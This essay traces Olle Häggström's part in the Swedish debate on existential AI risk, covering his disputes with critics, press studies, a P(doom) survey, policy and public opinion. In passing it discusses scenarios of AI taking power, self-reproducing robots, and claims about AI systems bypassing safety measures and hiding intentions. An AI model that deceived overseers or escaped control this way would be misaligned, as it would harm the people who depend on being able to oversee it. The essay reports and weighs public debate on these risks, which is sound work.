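While discussing the second argument, Häggström mentions that "three colleagues" had recently attacked his view of AI in an opinion article, stressing that statistical methods set the numbers inside a model. He calls this point a red herring. He doesn't name the colleagues, but the description would fit Johansson and her co-authors.

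The comparison with people is a good reply to Sundin's "not even a little", because a principle that would make every human being unintelligent can't be a good test of intelligence. But it shows only that the arguments against the models fail, and evidence that they do reason has to come from their performance. A sceptic can object that a clever answer may be partly recalled from the vast amount of text a model was trained on. Häggström addresses this with an example in which Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Because the proof had to rhyme, the model couldn't simply recite Euclid's, and it managed both the verse and the proof.

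None of this refutes Johansson's more careful position that ChatGPT was not close to general intelligence. A system can also reason about Ninja Turtles without being dangerous.

### Is the scenario a fantasy?

Häggström again gives his fullest answer to Sundin's other charge in the 2024 essay, where he defends his argument step by step. He argues from evolution that a machine could be vastly better than people at taking power. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind local search, and he thinks it would be bizarre if that process had happened to hit on the best possible mind. He adds that engineers can both imitate evolution and study the brain it made. He treats how soon somebody could build such a machine as a matter of judgement, because people and models are good at such different things that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. On whether the machine's goals would conflict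 with human welfare, he concedes that the theory of AI goals is not a mathematical theorem and that its conclusion is "not literally proven".

He also answers the complaint that AI risk sounds like science fiction. He replies that the 1969 moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920, as would the smartphone in 1980. These examples show that resembling science fiction is not an argument against a prediction, though many ideas from science fiction have not come true.

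So Sundin was wrong to say that the warnings had no basis, but he could fairly have said that the basis is largely theoretical. In a discussion on Twitter after the exchange, Sundin put the probability that AGI destroys humanity at 0%, because humanity will prevent it. In giving that reason, he conceded that there is something to prevent. Häggström answered that prevention was exactly what he was hoping and working for, and that people don't prevent what they refuse to take seriously.

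### The quarrel with Sundin, and his tone

Häggström was much ruder on his blog than he seems to have been in print. He called the Aftonbladet exchange the clear low point of his recent media appearances, compared Sundin's conduct with that of climate deniers and creationists, and accused him of pulling factual claims out of his arse. In a footnote, he wrote that the best academic credential Wikipedia listed for Sundin was "former student teacher". He then gave a reading list and offered a signed copy of *Tänkande maskiner*.

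Häggström had a real grievance, since by his account Sundin's rejoinder engaged with none of the theory he had set out in his reply. But his jibe about credentials is irrelevant to whether Sundin was right, and it probably made Sundin less likely to take his reading advice.

The dispute resumed in March 2024, when Sundin wrote about the pause letter in *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, an article in the Australian online magazine Quillette. According to the subheading, imagining something terrible "does not mean it will happen". Sundin quoted the Swedish-American physicist Max Tegmark, who had initiated the pause letter, as saying on Swedish radio that AI "will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin commented that Tegmark had offered no ifs or buts, "just the promise of certain doom".

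In *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, Häggström (2024) objected that "probably" does not mean "certain", and pointed to the rest of the broadcast. Less than half a minute after the quoted words, Tegmark asks what people can do to reach a more hopeful future, and he later says that a controlled superintelligence could cure all diseases and lift everyone out of poverty. Häggström is right about what Tegmark said, and Sundin's summary was false. But Häggström also accused Sundin of lying in the expectation that Quillette's readers wouldn't know Swedish, when a hostile or hasty reading would explain the mistake just as well. Sundin's irritation also had some basis, since "probably" implies a much higher risk than the 10% that Tegmark had earlier attributed to half of all AI researchers.

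Häggström declined to discuss the rest of the article. He had already written an opinion article and two blog posts about Sundin in 2023 and said he was sick of it. He did call Sundin's appointment to the Swedish government's AI commission a small sign of "governmental dysfunction". When a reader suggested in the comments that the two men were only playing roles, Häggström replied that the conflict was deeply serious and that, with humanity's survival at stake, he found the suggestion close to offensive.

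Other opponents were also rude. In August 2023 Johan Eddebo, a philosopher of religion, wrote in Dagens Nyheter of "gnomes, trolls, miracles and spirits". In his afterword for Fri Tanke, Häggström calls this ranting and argues that those who insist machines can never be intelligent are the ones assuming something almost supernatural in the human mind. There is no sign that Eddebo was answering Häggström in particular, or that anyone has replied to an article by Häggström in Dagens Nyheter or Svenska Dagbladet.

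He was milder in a debate with the mathematician David Sumpter, where he avoided the word "supernatural" and spoke of a "secret sauce". The 2024 essay ends by calling on AI ethicists and AI safety researchers to unite against those who want to speed AI up, among whom he counts Sundin. Yet a few pages earlier he offers possible reasons why ethicists dismiss the risk. He suggests that some have mocked science fiction so often that they have come to believe their own mockery, and that others see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups and can't make sense of a catastrophe that kills everybody equally. He calls this the most speculative part of the essay. It doesn't show that the ethicists are mistaken, and it is an odd way to address people he wants as allies.

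### Who profits from the fear?

In June 2023, Adam Wickberg (2023) argued in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, which summarised his article, presents it as a contribution to a cultural debate, not as a reply to Häggström. Wickberg points to OpenAI's stated goal of building AGI and to Sam Altman's promise that it will raise prosperity and growth to unimagined heights. Fear could help such a company, because people who believe its product might end the world will also believe the product is powerful.

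In a footnote to Fri Tanke's afterword, Häggström addresses an American version of this suspicion, that AI executives feign concern to distract politicians. He calls it a contrived and far-fetched conspiracy theory, obviously wrong to anyone with insight into the companies. Most of his readers cannot check this appeal to inside knowledge.

Häggström could have given a better answer with material from his other work. Turing warned about machines taking control in 1951, and Häggström wrote his first magazine article on the subject in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, so the companies can't have invented the worry. In any case, a claim can be true even if someone profits from it. Häggström also partly shares Wickberg's distrust. His comparison with ExxonMobil is about a company that talks of danger and carries on. In the afterword he warns against a kind of whitewashing in which a company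 cites its work on making chatbots polite as proof that it has the larger problem under control. He disagrees with Wickberg about the remedy, since he wants the companies stopped, and it is hard to see how the companies would profit from that.

### Opulens and uncertainty in both directions

Patrik Stigsson replied to the January 2026 essay in *Är AI ett hot?* ("Is AI a threat?"). Opulens introduced the reply by saying that Stigsson did not share the view that the race to superintelligence must be reined in. Stigsson then continued the argument with Nette Wermeld Enström, whose contribution had prompted Häggström's essay. In a further article, which Opulens headlined "Uncertainty cuts both ways", Stigsson maintained that nobody can have a monopoly on realism in the discussion of AI.

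This is a better objection than Sundin's, because it doesn't require anyone to be sure that the danger is imaginary. Someone as unsure as Häggström about how hard alignment is could hope that it turns out to be easy. But his July essay's argument that stopping too early is better than stopping too late also applies here. To justify carrying on despite the uncertainty, a critic would have to show that the chance of disaster is tiny, or that waiting would do much more harm than Häggström assumes.

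There is no record of Häggström answering Stigsson in print, and the July essay was directed at critics who dislike AI for reasons other than his.

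## Did he bring existential AI risk into Swedish public debate?

Up to the autumn of 2023, Häggström probably wrote more opinion articles on existential AI risk in leading Swedish newspapers than anyone else. But few such articles appeared, and the two big waves of attention, in spring 2023 and September 2026, both began in the United States. There is little sign that Swedish policy moved toward his views, and the opinion surveys can't show whether he changed anyone's mind.

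### One mathematician, four articles

The best evidence is the study by Bruinsma and colleagues. They searched a Swedish press archive for articles in debate or opinion sections that mentioned AI between 1 January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318, excluded those that mentioned AI only in passing, and kept 74. After removing the writers' names, they divided the texts among three coders with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science.

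The coders counted a risk only if it was part of an article's core argument. They classified concrete, existing problems as short-term risks, and existential threats or hypothetical scenarios as long-term risks. The long-term category is therefore somewhat wider than existential risk.

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
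| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NGOs | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

These entries add up to 74, but the study's separate totals for most groups differ slightly from them. For example, the separate total for politicians is 14 articles, but their entries add up to 12.

Bruinsma and colleagues also sorted the academics by discipline. Computer scientists wrote most often, but never about long-term risk. Mathematics has four entries under long-term risk, economics and philosophy three each, neuroscience two, and physics and data science one each. These 14 entries cover 11 articles, presumably because an article by an economist and a philosopher counts under both.

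The study attributes the four articles by a mathematician to a single unnamed author, though elsewhere it calls Häggström a "leading scholar in the national and international debate". It is fairly safe to infer that he wrote them, because the study's example of a long-term-risk article is the Russian roulette piece in Göteborgs-Posten, which is almost certainly his.

Four of 11 is about 36%. However, the study's text gives the number of articles by mathematicians as four, while its table gives five, including one on short-term risk. The text most likely refers only to the four on long-term risk. If the text's four included the short-term article, the single author would have at least three of the 11, or 27%. With so few articles, recoding one changes the share by nine percentage points.

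If the four are his, he wrote more than any other academic in the study, because no other discipline has more than three entries. But other people wrote the remaining seven, so existential risk would have reached the opinion pages without him, though less often.

Moa Johansson, who had answered Häggström in Göteborgs-Posten, co-authored the study and was apparently one of the coders. She declared that the material included two of her own articles, which the other coders handled. The declaration doesn't cover Häggström's articles, so she may have coded them. This probably made little difference, since an article about Russian roulette with humanity would be hard to code as anything but a warning of long-term risk.

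A more serious limitation is that the study counts articles and doesn't measure their effects. It also leaves out news, radio and the culture pages, where Swedish papers print many argumentative essays. Bruinsma and colleagues start from agenda-setting theory, which holds that newspapers influence which issues people think about more than the opinions they hold. They cite Swedish research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that people came to see an issue as more important when traditional media covered it more, but found no such effect for issues low on the media agenda. Eleven opinion articles in almost 24 years is very little coverage, so on this theory the articles alone are unlikely to have changed the public's priorities.

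### Where the attention came from

Dagens Nyheter's 2017 feature, prompted by the research programme Häggström had organised, is the clearest case of him causing coverage. In 2023 he also provoked a public argument in Göteborgs-Posten a month before the pause letter, so he was not simply reacting to the letter.

However, he was writing after the release of ChatGPT, when the number of opinion articles on AI was already growing. He said the pause letter prompted most of the calls he got from journalists that spring.

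The physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the letter, had at least as good a claim to public attention. Bruinsma and colleagues describe him as a vocal academic whom national media sometimes call on as an expert, and Tegmark may well be the one physicist in their material with an article on long-term risk. On 1 August 2023 he presented an episode of *Sommar*, a popular public radio series in which a guest has more than an hour to talk. In the passages that Häggström transcribed, Tegmark compares human extinction through AI to a child cycling over a precipice despite repeated warnings. He also says he became an activist partly to preserve the benefits AI could bring people.

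A national radio programme of that length can reach people who never read debate pages. But the two men were allies with much the same message, and no audience study separates their effects.

Many of the ideas also came from elsewhere, for example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Making work from abroad available in Swedish, as Häggström has done since 2014, is a contribution to the Swedish debate even when the ideas aren't his own. He has continued to bring such work to his readers. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) warned on 11 November that humanity is in very deep trouble unless it pulls the emergency brakes almost at once. His main evidence was a report by METR on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, head of the American safety organisation Redwood Research, who put the chance of superintelligence within a year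 at about one in three.

The wave of media coverage in September 2026 did not depend on Häggström. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest and warned people not to underestimate the technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. The Swedish news agency TT had reported the story by 10 September. *AI-forskare varnar* ("AI researchers warn"; Norbergh, 2026) covered the warnings of Coxon and a second researcher, and Ålandstidningen, a Swedish-language paper in Finland, ran the article under a headline saying that AI could kill everyone.

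Sceptics responded within days. In *Svensk professor om AI-risken* ("Swedish professor on the AI risk"), published on the business site Dagens PS, Söderlund (2026) reported a professor's view that the risk was low but impossible to rule out. Two days later the same site ran Gullström's (2026) column *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales argument"). Gullström pointed out that Anthropic was preparing a record stock market listing the same week its researchers warned of extinction. He wrote that the hundreds of experts all disagreed with one another, and that the only certainty was that they would be wrong.

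Adam Wickberg had made a similar argument about profit in 2023. The argument doesn't fit Coxon well, because resigning in protest is unlikely to promote an employer. Gullström's point about the experts doesn't justify calm either, since forecasters can be too optimistic.

### Svenska Dagbladet asks the researchers

On 11 November 2026, Svenska Dagbladet published a survey of P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The reporter, Henning Eklund, got answers from about 50 researchers in relevant fields on how likely it was that advanced AI would, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Häggström described the survey on his blog the next day in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* ("Three answers to the question of whether mathematicians are more inclined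 than others") (2026).

The survey answers varied enormously, but the three highest all came from the Chalmers mathematicians Häggström, Torbjörn Lundh and Johan Wästlund. Häggström introduces the survey with this ranking rather than the percentages. The ranking alone doesn't show how worried the three are, since their figures could be 30% or 90%.

Eklund asked the three Chalmers mathematicians whether their ranking as the most worried was a local accident or had something to do with being mathematicians. Pure chance is a poor explanation, because if they were the only Chalmers mathematicians among 50 people, and no more likely than the others to be worried, the probability that they would take the top three places is 1 in 19,600. But Eklund noticed the pattern only after seeing the answers, and he might have found some other cluster just as remarkable. Häggström's views were also well known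 before anyone asked him.

#### A taboo among computer scientists?

Häggström answered that he didn't want to suggest that mathematicians generally see more clearly than other people. If many of the respondents were computer scientists, he thought, the better question was why they judged the risk so badly. He traces this misjudgment to two deep slumps in AI research, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, which researchers later blamed on extravagant promises that led to disappointment and lost funding. Speculating about future AI then became taboo, and he believes the taboo survives in computer science departments even though most of those who lived through the slumps have retired or died. People who refuse to discuss anything more advanced than today's systems easily come to assume that progress is about to stop, which makes existential risk easy to dismiss.

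He admits his evidence is anecdotal and that he can't be certain. The explanation fits the finding that none of the computer scientists in the 2024 study wrote about long-term risk. But they would have been just as silent if they knew enough about the technology to have good reasons to think the danger remote. One could test his idea by asking computer scientists how far they expect AI to advance by 2050 and what their P(doom) is. If those who expect rapid progress also give a low P(doom), the taboo can't be the main reason.

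The theory also has to account for computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the most prominent people to raise the alarm. By contrast, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers, a much larger group than Eklund's 50, and found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. But researchers who are preoccupied with other things could still put the risk at several per cent, so the finding doesn't show that their P(doom) is low.

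#### Wästlund's noughts and crosses

Wästlund gave a different explanation in his letter. He had known the other two for many years and couldn't rule out that they had influenced him, even if they seldom met in the coffee room. But he was sure that mathematical thinking had something to do with it.

As a schoolboy in the 1980s, he wrote a short program that played a Swedish form of noughts and crosses in which the aim is to get five in a row. The program never looked ahead. It scored each empty square by how much a move there would help its own row or block the opponent's, then took the highest-scoring square. His classmates were surprised by how well it played, since the game seemed to require planning and an understanding of what the opponent wanted.

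Wästlund concludes that people still underestimate what they haven't yet seen. Nobody has seen a robot gather materials and build a copy of itself, but the mathematicians John von Neumann and John Conway proved long ago that self-copying machines are possible, using simple grid worlds with their own laws of nature. One risk Wästlund therefore takes seriously is an ecosystem of robots that maintain and reproduce themselves. The proof answers the objection that machines can't copy themselves even in principle, but it doesn't show how likely such an ecosystem is before 2050, which was Eklund's question.

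Mathematicians elsewhere have also become alarmed, for reasons unrelated to Chalmers. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the Royal Society's president. Green argues that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see for themselves how worryingly fast AI is developing. That summer Jacob Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Tsimerman feared extinction and saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

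This suggests a simpler explanation than the taboo: AI has overtaken mathematicians at their own work sooner than it has most other academics. That can't explain Häggström's worry, which began long before, but it might explain some of his colleagues' worry. The alarm isn't universal. Gowers, a Fields medallist, had until recently worried more about climate change, and he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried he should be.

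#### The estimate of zero

Häggström thought several of the survey's low estimates were backed by remarkably bad reasons, and he singled out Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University. Papapetrou put the risk at zero because nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately bypass safety measures, hide their intentions or act in ways people can't control.

Häggström makes two objections, assuming Eklund reported the reasoning correctly. He finds the factual claim bizarre after that year's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and wonders whether Papapetrou reads the news. His other objection is that the lack of a clear demonstration that something can happen doesn't make its probability zero. IFK Göteborg could still have a chance in a match against Hammarby, for example, even if nobody had clearly shown that they can beat such a team this late in the season.

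The football example refutes the argument as quoted. Even if Papapetrou were right about every system built so far, the question was about the years until 2050. He may have meant only that the risk was too small to put a number on, but then he would need a different reason. The objection rules out a risk of zero but doesn't support a high figure. It also doesn't contradict the professor quoted in Dagens PS, who thinks the risk is low but not excluded.

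### Government and parliament

Politicians are the most clearly silent group in the 2024 study. It describes the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI in general, and regulation as happening at EU level. A Swedish campaigner therefore had limited hope of bringing about national legislation, however persuasive his articles were.

The steps the government did take went in a different direction from Häggström's demands. In December 2023 it appointed Mathias Sundin, who had written in Aftonbladet that AI needed no pause, to its AI Commission. The commission's report of November 2024 was a roadmap for making Sweden more competitive in AI. *AI blir vardag* ("AI becomes part of everyday life"; Weissenbilder, Wessman and Bergström, 2026) reports that a year later the government instructed more than 100 public agencies to report on how they could become better at using AI. These policies don't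 amount to a rejection of Häggström's case, since they are mainly about a different subject and he doesn't object to most everyday uses of AI.

TT's story about Coxon appeared three days before the parliamentary election of 13 September 2026, so the parties had hardly any time to respond. There is no evidence that existential risk became an election issue, or that any party took up Häggström's demand for a halt.

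### Public opinion

Weissenbilder and colleagues analysed the 2025 survey by the SOM Institute, a University of Gothenburg centre that has polled Swedes every year since 1986. They found that 35% of respondents were pessimistic about AI's effect on society and 25% about its effect on themselves. Close to 40% were neither optimistic nor pessimistic about its effect on society.

People were far more worried that false information made with AI would affect democratic elections. Some 54% were very worried about this, and another 34% were fairly worried. Only two threats in the survey made more people very worried. Johansson wanted the debate to concentrate on present-day harms like this one, and most of the risk articles in the 2024 study were about such harms.

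In the survey, a third of respondents on the right were optimistic about how AI would affect society, compared with a fifth of those on the left. Häggström's argument doesn't obviously belong to either side, since a superintelligence that no one could control would threaten both.

SOM-institutet collected the data for *Svensk AI-opinion 2023* (2026) by sending questionnaires to a random sample of 33,750 people. It received answers from 52% of those it could reach, with younger people less likely to reply. About 1,700 people received and answered the questions on AI, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of a little over two percentage points.

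Since 2023 the institute has also asked whether AI is a threat to humanity. This is the question closest to Häggström's subject, but it can't measure his influence. The first of these surveys took place when ChatGPT was almost a year old, and after the pause letter, Tegmark's broadcast and all of Häggström's known newspaper articles from that year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Later changes would also be hard to attribute to him, because people were gaining their own experience of AI. Weissenbilder and colleagues report that the share who had never used a chatbot fell from 72% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, though clearer wording in the last survey probably explains some of the drop.

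A newer survey, which the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) conducted in March 2026, comes closer to asking about humanity's future. It used a web panel, which is less reliable than a random sample. According to Futurion's press release, fewer than one in four Swedes felt hopeful about what AI means for the future of humanity. IT-Branschen's *Swedes believe AI will make almost everything worse*, apparently about the same survey, lists disinformation, unemployment, war and terrorism among the problems that Swedes expect AI to worsen. People can lack hope for any of those reasons without expecting extinction. Futurion also found that the Swedish answers were similar to those from an earlier study of five other countries, where hardly anyone can have read Häggström's articles in Swedish.
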